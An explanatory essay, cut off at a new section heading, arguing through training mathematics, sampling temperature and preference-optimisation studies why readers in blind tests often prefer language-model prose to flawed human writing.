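# Why audiences often prefer the output of trained AI models to flawed human work

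## The claim, its premises and how models are trained

In a blind test of writing, a reader compares a passage by a person with one by a large language model, a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on a vast body of human writing, and picks the better one without knowing which is which. In 2026 the New York Times published such a test as an online quiz of five pairs. One pair had a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan that calls science "a profound source of spirituality" and a passage about people being made of "matter forged in dying stars". Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, wrote the second after being given Sagan's passage and asked for its own version in its own voice. The essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports that 65 percent of quiz takers preferred Claude's passage to Sagan's. In the other four pairs, against Cormac McCarthy,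 Ursula K. Le Guin, Hilary Mantel and Elizabeth Bishop, the model received between 44 and 50 percent of the votes.

Averaged over the five pairs, the result is close to a tie, and the human writers were famous. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, thinks the quiz was badly designed but considers it well established that people modestly prefer AI output in blind comparisons. The headline of Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) makes the same claim more strongly.

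One explanation starts from how models learn and ends with what readers like. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that learns from many people's work, with the usual way of sampling its output, loses the errors and oddities of individual authors.
2. Further training for human approval pushes its text closer still to the typical, meaning what is most common for its kind.
3. People who judge blind like what is easy to read and typical.
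4. They therefore tend to prefer the model's output to flawed human work.

The first two premises are about text, and researchers can check them by measuring how predictable a model's output is, without asking any reader. The third is about people, and psychologists were studying it before language models existed. A blind test directly tests only the conclusion. If readers pick the model's passage, the result fits the argument but may fit other explanations equally well.

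Read quotes Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, whose participants did slightly worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts like the simpler AI poems because they are easier to understand, and mistake the complexity of human poems for machine incoherence. Read suspects instead that readers first decide which text sounds human and then prefer it, because they want to prefer human work. On his account, readers prefer smooth prose only as long as they associate smoothness with people, and the preference could reverse once they learn to associate it with machines. The third premise would then describe only a temporary habit of readers in the 2020s.

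### Learning to predict human text

Developers first cut their text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The model receives a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "It was a dark and stormy", a model might give "night" a probability of 0.9 and "evening" 0.02. Training compares these numbers with the token that the human author in fact wrote. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token: about 0.1 if the author wrote "night", about 3.9 if the author wrote "evening". Summed over a text, this is the cross-entropy loss, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, sets out in essentially this form:

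$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (billions of them in current models) that determine its predictions. The loss divided by the number of tokens is the text's surprise, which is low when the text is predictable.

To lower the loss, the computer calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have made the author's tokens more probable, and by how much. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that makes those tokens more probable. This is one step of gradient descent, and training repeats it over many batches of text. A phrase that thousands of authors use shifts the parameters in the same direction thousands of times, while one author's peculiar phrase does so only once or twice, and what everyone else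 wrote in similar places shifts them the other way. The loss also has no term for quality, so a misprint and a brilliant unexpected word, both improbable tokens, raise it in the same way.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models first learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then from another 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then from long documents. This phase produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert, the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued through the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders, much as a badly copied web page might.

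A base model supplies only probabilities, and a separate rule picks each token. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At a lower temperature $T$, it first raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $T = 0.5$, three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up at roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. When $T$ is close to zero, the program picks the most likely token almost every time.

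The first premise depends on this setting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that, in an idealised case, a model that matches its sources perfectly cannot outperform the best of them when sampled at temperature 1, because its output is their average. Such a model would reproduce misprints and strangeness as often as humans produce them. A low temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote, which can outperform every individual source. But Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that errors cancel when each source makes different ones, while a misconception that most sources share can win the vote.

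### Learning what people approve of

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss described above on different text. Developers choose example questions with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers. Lambert tried the same opening about the president on Tülu 3 405B, a fully post-trained model, and got two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his terms.

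Next, the fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a person marks which is better. Some projects have let people record how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce this to a win or loss when they train on it. The winning answer only has to be better than the one it is compared with, so it may still be wrong or poor.

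Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score that predicts how people would judge it. In preference optimisation, the assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further gradient steps make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. A newer version of preference optimisation, which Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, leaves out the reward model and takes gradient steps directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Both versions reward the model for whole answers that are judged better than others, whereas supervised fine-tuning rewards it for predicting the next token of a given answer.

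In practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers repeat the cycle several times, and AI judges can supply comparisons in place of people, at the risk of passing on their own biases. Many recent models also learn from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, but this method is hard to apply to poetry. The comparisons probably have the most influence on a model's prose style. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, and he objects to the common view that style is therefore superficial. The stage is also short. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the first phase of training took about 47 days, while all of post-training, which includes the preference stage, took about nine. Lambert expects post-training's share to keep growing.

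Read points out that a newspaper quiz closely resembles the comparison stage, since in both a person sees two texts and picks one. Preference optimisation prepares a model for this situation, which gives it an advantage that no human novelist has had. That advantage should not be overstated, because in the standard recipe both texts in a training comparison come from a model. The training rewards beating another machine's answer to a user's request, and experiments are needed to show whether that skill carries over to a contest with McCarthy or Mantel.

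### What "compelling" can mean

People may call a text compelling because they chose it over another, gave it a high score, lost themselves in it, bought it or went back to it years later. These measures can rank the same texts differently, even when the readers are the same. Suppose 100 readers score two stories from 1 to 5. Sixty of them give the first story a 3 and the second a 2. The other forty give the first a 2 and the second a 5. If each reader picks the story they scored higher, the first wins a blind comparison by 60 to 40, but the second has the higher average score, 3.2 against 2.6. If only readers who give a story a 5 buy it, the second sells forty copies and the first sells none. Scores like these could come from a smooth story that few people mind and an odd one that a minority loves.

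Whether readers prefer AI output depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words that trained writers and three AI models wrote in the style of well-known authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, 516 college-educated general readers favoured the AI excerpts for writing quality, picking them in 50 to 62 percent of trials depending on the model. They had no clear preference on closeness to the author's style. They also hardly agreed with one another about quality, despite their modest overall preference for the AI excerpts. A group of 28 expert readers, all with graduate training in creative writing, favoured the human excerpts for both quality and style, with odds of six to one or more.

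Readers' ratings of a story also need not match how absorbed they feel. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports an experiment in which readers often rated AI stories higher, at least until they learned who had written them. Appel, Malecki and colleagues had ChatGPT and 100 students write stories from similar prompts, then gave each of 380 readers one story. Readers found the AI stories as novel and entertaining as the students' stories, but felt less absorbed in the world of the story, which the researchers linked to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns. The students' stories were therefore more compelling if "compelling" means absorbing, but not if it means entertaining.

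These tests are weaker evidence of what people would buy or reread, because a reader who picks a paragraph has spent only a few seconds on it and paid nothing. FlowingData (2026) noted that the short, isolated passages in the New York Times quiz don't need sustained coherence, and guessed that longer ones would favour human writers for now.

### What counts as a flaw

The word "flawed" in the conclusion is just as loose. It can mean an error, such as a misprint or a character whose eyes change colour between chapters, a lack of skill, as when a beginner writes dialogue that no one would speak, or a deliberate choice that a reader dislikes. In the McCarthy passage from the quiz, a character says of war, "As well ask men what they think of stone." The word order is strange and the sentence has no question mark. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* cites its metaphor as an example of great skill,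 but half of the quiz takers preferred Claude's passage about a church without a roof.

The first premise applies best to errors, since each writer makes different ones and a majority vote removes them. It applies less well to lack of skill. If most people write wooden dialogue, a model that learns from everyone will write it too, unless the later training for approval happens to remove it. Deliberate oddity is removed along with error, because both consist of tokens that few other writers would have put there. Whether the result is an improvement therefore depends on the reader and on who wrote the original, since the same process removes both careless mistakes and daring choices.

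It matters who wrote the human work in an experiment. Appel and colleagues used students, whose stories were presumably flawed in the ordinary sense. The writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had graduate training, so a win for the model there is weak evidence about flawed work and better evidence about what general readers value. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares several sets of AI and human stories. In one set, literary critics judged AI stories against those of the novelist Patricio Pron and preferred the AI story about 13 percent of the time.

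## What learning from human text keeps and what it removes

A model that imitated human writing perfectly would reproduce its flaws at the same rate. If AI prose has fewer flaws than human prose, the cause must be real models' imperfect imitation, the way a program picks tokens from their probabilities, or post-training.

### What a perfect imitator would write

Take one point in a text. Let $p(a)$ be the share of authors who would continue with token $a$, and $q(a)$ the probability that the model gives to it. The average loss at this point splits into two parts:

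$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) \;+\; \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the human choices. It measures how unpredictable the authors are, and training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. It is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the human probabilities exactly.

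Suppose 90 percent of authors correctly write "its" at some point in a sentence and 10 percent write "it's". A model that gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33. A model that has partly learned to correct the mistake, and gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, has a higher average loss of about 0.47, because its loss is 4.6 for the tenth of authors who write "it's". A model that gave "it's" a probability of zero would have an infinite loss.

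The same holds for whole texts, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 would write bad novels in the same proportion as people do. Because misprints cluster in careless texts, it would also make more errors when continuing a careless paragraph than a polished one. A well-written prompt can therefore improve the output without any change to the model.

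Real models never get this far. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters that has learned from $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

No model can remove $L_0$, but the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Anything that imitation alone removes from human writing is lost because these two terms are not zero.

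### Frequent patterns come first

Some of the shortfall comes from gradient descent. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain it with a deliberately simple case. Each word $k$ has its own parameter $w_k$, which should reach zero, and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}w_k^2$. The total loss weights each word by its frequency $\pi_k$, so the gradient for a rare word is small. With a step size of $\eta$, the error that remains after $t$ steps is

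$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\,\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

With a step size of 1, 100 training steps remove almost all the error for a word that makes up 10 percent of the text, but only 1 percent of the error for a word that makes up 0.01 percent. Larger steps do not solve the problem, because they make training unstable for the most common words.

Uncommon words together make up much of any text because there are so many of them. The second most common word is roughly half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on down a very long list. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and sorted its vocabulary by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups. Adam, for years the default optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to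 the parameters), made progress on all ten. It rescales each parameter's step by the size of recent gradients, which cancels much of the effect of frequency. The simplest version of the argument, in which common patterns drown out rare ones, is therefore most accurate for plain gradient descent, which developers of large language models rarely use.

Researchers had long observed that neural networks, which include language models, fit simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed that this also applies to the statistics of the data. Networks first learn simple statistics, such as averages, and only later the relations among many parts of an image or text.

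Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, extended this to language, where the simplest statistic is how often each token occurs and the next is how often each pair occurs. They generated nonsense that matched real text in only one of these respects, then measured how well the Pythia family of open language models predicted it at different stages of training. The models' prediction error on the nonsense first fell, then rose as they came to rely on longer patterns that the nonsense lacked. Late in training it fell again, because the models could by then adapt to strange text as they processed it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found the same sequence of single tokens, pairs and longer runs in models of different designs and sizes. Image generators also learn simple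 statistics before complex ones, according to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026).

Reviewing this work in *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that the underlying bias is simply towards unusually frequent patterns, and that nature and our ways of collecting data happen to favour simple ones. If so, a model trained on prose should learn a long stock phrase early and a short, odd one late.

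### When rare patterns never arrive

The order of learning affects the finished model only if training stops, or the model runs out of capacity, before it learns the rare patterns. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning of rare facts can begin abruptly as their share of the training data rises. The researchers invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birthplace, an employer and three other facts, and mixed them with ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above 30 percent, its accuracy began to climb steadily. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, because the model has limited capacity and training uses it wherever that lowers the total loss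 most. A fact about one invented person lowers the loss very little. Similar thresholds appeared in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Huang and colleagues worked out a similar rule for a simplified network. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's importance within that task, and a network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility. In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps, presented it briefly, and withheld it again. Small networks learned a little of the task each time but lost it before the next presentation, because updates for common tasks overwrote it. Large networks retained what they had learned, because they had already learned the common tasks, which no longer produced strong updates. The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text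 with new tasks added at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

Real facts show the same pattern. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gave trained models more documents about named things such as places. The models learned little about the rarely mentioned ones and never learned several of them at all. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can often get a lower loss on a rare fact by predicting a generic continuation than by predicting the true name.

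How much a model fails to learn from human text also depends on the optimiser used to train it. Muon, a newer optimiser that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V4 model, rescales each update so that strong and weak patterns in it move the parameters equally. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon learned rare facts better than Adam did. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that this equal treatment can also make a network worse at finding shared rules. The network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but was trained on only some of the pairings. Plain gradient descent found the shared rule and handled the unseen pairings, whereas a simplified Muon memorised the pairings it had seen. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz,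 2026) then showed that noise from small batches of data can make Muon learn strong patterns before weak ones again. The two findings are not fully consistent, since the translation task already used batches.

These experiments all concern facts, tasks and word frequencies, so extending them to literary style takes some guesswork. The mannerisms of a novelist with one forgotten book are presumably rare patterns, unlike those of Hemingway, whom thousands of people have quoted, taught and parodied. Larger models retain more rare patterns, and the models people use for writing are far larger than most of those in these studies. Imitation probably removes some individual habits, especially those of obscure writers, but removes fewer as models get larger.

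### Too little variety or too much

Imperfect imitation can add variety to prose, so missing the rare patterns does not by itself make it smooth. A model that has learned only how often each token occurs, and samples at temperature 1, produces word salad that is more erratic than human writing, even though every word in it may be common. Variety can also come from mixing authors' habits. If one author always writes "grey" and another always writes "gray", a model that cannot tell the two authors apart gives each spelling a probability of one half and may use both on the same page, which neither author would do.

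Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied which way the error usually goes in supervised fine-tuning. Their measure of variety is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

$$C(q) = \sum_a q(a)^2$$

Two equally likely answers give 0.5, and answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82. The ratio $R$ is the model's figure divided by the human one. An $R$ above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and an $R$ below 1 means it varies more than they do.

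Let $b$ be the difference between the model's probabilities, averaged over many training runs, and the human ones. Skobelev and colleagues show that the average ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\,\text{variance between runs} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b\,\right]$$

The first two terms in the brackets cannot be negative, so they push towards repetition. The last term can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to what people commonly say, as a nearly untrained model does. It can then outweigh the other two, so a model that imitates limited data can err in either direction. The researchers found errors in both directions when they trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages.

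They then had four open assistant models with 2 to 4 billion parameters answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. Before any fine-tuning on real responses, three of the four gave less varied answers than people did, with median ratios of human to model variety between 1.61 and 2.92. At a ratio of 2.92, the model offered about a third as many effective choices as people did. After about 3,000 examples of human answers, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys. The model that started closest to human variety first got worse, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one American survey, before it recovered. For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of whole programs. The starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions brought every model closer to 1.

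Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in variety must close as imitation improves:

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

This guarantee is useful for a single choice, where a divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. It is much weaker for a story, because the divergences of successive tokens add up. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token passage has a divergence of 5, and the formula then allows a gap of more than 2, even though the gap cannot exceed 1. The experiments also leave doubt about fiction, because they involved answering survey questions and writing short programs, which are very different tasks. The models had also been through post-training, so some of their initial sameness may come from preference optimisation, which often narrows what a model produces.

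Even so, the study undermines a common version of the first premise, that learning from many people automatically produces output blander than any one person's. Imitation alone can make output too bland or too chaotic, but with enough data both errors are small. A dependable smoothing effect has to come from how a program samples.

### Averages and majority votes

The work of Zhang and colleagues on "transcendence", their term for a model that outperforms everyone it learned from, separates the effect of imitation from that of sampling. They assume that $k$ experts respond to the same situations, that each supplies an equal share of the data, and that a reward $R$ measures how good a response is. A perfect imitator $\hat f$ has the average of the experts' probabilities. Because expected reward is also an average over responses, Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues follows in one line:

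$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

Suppose three players make moves worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 on average. A model that imitates each of them a third of the time averages 0.6, which is better than two of the players but worse than the best one.

The equal shares matter because, in real text, lawyers write more about trials than sailors do, and sailors write more about ships. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, an imitator can beat both only if the better expert on a topic also tends to write more about it. In their simulations, a model trained on experts who each knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, but wrote mainly about what they knew, could reach nearly perfect accuracy. A language model may therefore describe both a courtroom and a ship's rigging more accurately than a novelist who knows only one of them. This advantage comes from breadth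 and does not require the model to remove anyone's quirks.

Lowering the temperature can make an imitator better than the experts it learned from. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who are both usually wrong. If each finds the right move 45 percent of the time and otherwise makes a favourite blunder, different for each expert, then the right move has an average probability of 0.45 and each blunder has 0.275. At a temperature near zero, the imitator plays the right move every time, although both experts blunder more often than not. Low temperature therefore acts as a majority vote, though strictly the winning move needs only a higher probability than any other. The same effect is possible with a single expert who makes random mistakes, because the mistakes vary while the correct response stays the same.

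Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each training game was a string of characters giving the moves and the result, without the board, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500, well above anyone in their data. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players in its data at any temperature.

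The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 30 percent of the time, up from 23. We would expect such uneven gains if the vote among players mainly prevents blunders. Weak players often play sensibly for many moves and then lose the game with a single blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

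To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In this explanation, stronger players share more of their weaknesses, so a vote among them corrects fewer mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves by the group capped at 1500 varied less than those by the weaker groups. This supports the explanation, but three groups are too few to settle it.

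The simulations by Abreu and colleagues give cleaner evidence because the researchers controlled the mistakes. They created 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of a set of invented facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts' statements answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed near the experts' 20 percent at temperature 1.

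### Ten writers at one choice

The same arithmetic works for prose. Suppose ten writers face the same choice of word. Each makes the one sound choice 60 percent of the time and otherwise introduces a flaw that none of the others would. Averaged over the ten, the sound choice has a probability of 0.6 and each of the ten flaws has a probability of 0.04. At temperature 1, a model that imitates the writers perfectly produces 40 flaws per 100 choices, the same rate as theirs.

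At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is $1/0.5 = 2$, so the sound choice becomes $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Each flaw becomes $0.04^2 = 0.0016$, and all ten together come to 0.016. After rescaling, the share of flaws is

$$\frac{0.016}{0.36+0.016} \approx 0.043$$

or about 4 per 100 choices. Individual flaws have nearly vanished, much as blemishes do in an averaged photograph of many faces.

Suppose instead that all ten writers share one flaw, such as a cliché each uses 40 percent of the time. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36 for the sound choice and 0.16 for the cliché, so the cliché's share falls to about 31 percent. If the writers had used the cliché 60 percent of the time, the lower temperature would have raised its share to 69 percent.

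Both cases have only one good choice, which is unusual in prose. If six equally good words split the 60 percent evenly, each has a probability of only 10 percent, and a worse word could be more likely than any of them.

| What the ten writers do | Flaws per 100 choices at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Private flaws, one sound choice | 40 | 4 |
| One shared flaw, one sound choice | 40 | 31 |
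| Private flaws, six sound choices | 40 | 21 |
| One shared flaw, six sound choices | 40 | 73 |

In the last row, the lower temperature makes the writing worse. Most of the writers' choices are good, but they vary so much that the cliché is the most common single choice. Lowering the temperature makes the most common choice more likely, and that choice may be a stock phrase even when most writers avoid it.

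A brilliant choice that only one writer would make becomes as rare as that writer's private flaw. Its probability also falls from 4 percent to about 0.4 percent. In a model of that writer alone, the choice would start at 40 percent and, with one ordinary alternative, fall only to about 31 percent at the lower temperature. Distinctive writing mostly disappears here because the model mixes the writer's choices with those of nine others before the temperature is lowered.

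Programs have other ways to avoid unlikely tokens. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* notes that standard sampling methods discard the least probable tokens, including some that are rare but correct. In the first case above, a rule that discarded every token with a probability below 0.05 would remove all ten private flaws and any private brilliance, but keep the shared cliché, which has a probability of 0.4.

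### Chess has right moves and fiction does not

Zhang and colleagues chose chess partly because it has a precise measure of skill. All players want to win, and each move either improves their chance of winning or doesn't. The researchers' proofs depend on this kind of reward. Fiction has no agreed score, so a critic may reasonably object that there is no correct sentence for a majority vote to pick. The researchers also report that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but those questions have correct answers too.

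The objection does not apply to errors of spelling, grammar or continuity. These have right answers, or close to it, so the vote should work about as well on them as it does in chess.

The reward in the mathematics can be any measure, including the share of readers who like a sentence. By that measure, a low temperature improves the writing whenever the most likely choice is also the most liked. The chess experiments don't show that it usually is. That claim is part of the third premise, which is about what readers enjoy, and a reader who enjoys the unexpected will score the same sentences differently.

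Another difficulty is that readers respond to a whole passage, while a model samples one token at a time. Suppose a passage contains twenty choices like the first one above, and count each departure from the common choice as a personal touch, good or bad. The writers in the group depart from it 40 percent of the time, so only about one in 27,000 of their passages would have no personal touches. At a temperature of 0.5, about 42 percent of the model's passages would have none. Each choice in such a passage is one that every writer in the group would usually make, but almost none of them would make all twenty. This predictability may bore people in a story, though it does no harm in chess, where a player can choose the obvious good move every time.

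The failure of the model at 1500 is perhaps the most useful result for judging human writing. Beginners may well resemble competent writers who make random mistakes, in which case a vote among them would produce something better than any of them wrote. Mantel and McCarthy differ in more than their mistakes. Averaging their work would remove what each does differently, and there is no reason to expect the remainder to be better than either writer's work. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their result shows a model can remove errors, and say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

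## How optimising for approval favours typical text

A low temperature narrows a model's output only while the setting stays low. Preference optimisation can narrow the model's own probabilities, so that its answers become more typical even at a temperature of 1. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives this effect from the assumption that annotators, the people who compare answers for developers, tend to pick the more typical of two equally good answers.

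### From annotators' taste to the model's probabilities

Let $q_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of giving the whole answer $y$ to some prompt, which is a rough measure of how typical the answer is. *Verbalized Sampling* writes the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log q_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the annotators' taste for typical text. (This $\alpha$ and the $\beta$ below have nothing to do with the exponents in the earlier formula for a model's loss.) Preference optimisation then looks for new probabilities $q$ that earn a high average reward without moving far from the base model:

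$$\max_q \;\; \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

The second term is the penalty for leaving the base model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the whole expression into

$$-\beta \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $q$ and a distribution proportional to $q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. That divergence is smallest when the two match, so the best possible $q$ is that distribution. Substituting the reward from the first formula, and using the fact that $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log q_0}$ equals $q_0^{\alpha/\beta}$, gives

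$$q^*(y) \;\propto\; q_0(y)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If annotators have no preference for typical text, $\alpha$ is zero and $\gamma$ is 1, so equally good answers keep the relative odds they had in the base model. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ larger than 1 and shifts those odds further towards the answers that were already more likely. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

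Suppose the base model gives three equally funny jokes about coffee probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 3, so the probabilities are cubed to 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, then rescaled to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 so that they add up to 1. The chance that two people who ask for a joke get the same one rises from 38 to 64 percent.

The model can still favour a less typical joke, but only if that joke is better by a large enough margin. The model tells the third joke as often as the first only if the third joke's quality is higher by $(\alpha+\beta)\log(0.5/0.2)$. This margin is about $0.9\beta$ when annotators have no preference for typical text and about $2.7\beta$ in this example. Weakening the penalty does not remove the margin, because the part that comes from $\alpha$ remains even when $\beta$ is close to zero.

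### What the ratings show

To check whether $\alpha$ is positive, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Being one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in the pair multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates of $\alpha$ fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

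Answers matched on correctness can still differ in other kinds of quality. An answer can have all its facts right but contain a muddled sentence or an abrupt change of subject, which makes it less probable under the base model and gives people good reason to find it less helpful. Part of the estimated $\alpha$ may therefore reflect real quality that the correctness rating doesn't measure. A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same weakness. Five base models gave the higher probability to the preferred answer in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs from four datasets, but this would also happen if better answers were more predictable.

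The difference matters less for the second premise than for the claim that annotators are biased. Even if typical text is also clearer, training for approval still makes a model's output more typical. The difference does matter for fiction, where an unusual sentence can be clear. HelpSteer's raters judged how helpful an assistant's answers were, and nobody has shown that $\alpha$ is the same when people compare short stories.

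### How large the effect could be

The derivation also doesn't match the data, because the formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, whereas the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token. The estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into the formula, since that would count the annotators' taste once for every token. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it would give an incorrect $\gamma$ of 6.7, which would remove nearly all variety.

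If all the answers have the same length of $L$ tokens, the correct value for the formula is $\alpha/L$, so that $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/(L\beta)$. The result then depends heavily on the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ran experiments with values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. With $\alpha$ at 0.57, the values of $\gamma$ are:

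| | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke of 20 tokens | 1.29 | 3.9 | 30 |
| A story of 500 tokens | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

At the strongest of these penalties, the probabilities of the three jokes would change only from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17, and stories would hardly change. At the weakest, the model would tell one joke almost every time. These figures are rough because real answers differ in length and real training never reaches the exact optimum. The derivation shows the direction of the effect, but we cannot determine from the HelpSteer estimates alone whether the effect on a model's stories is large or negligible.

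### Sameness without a taste for the typical

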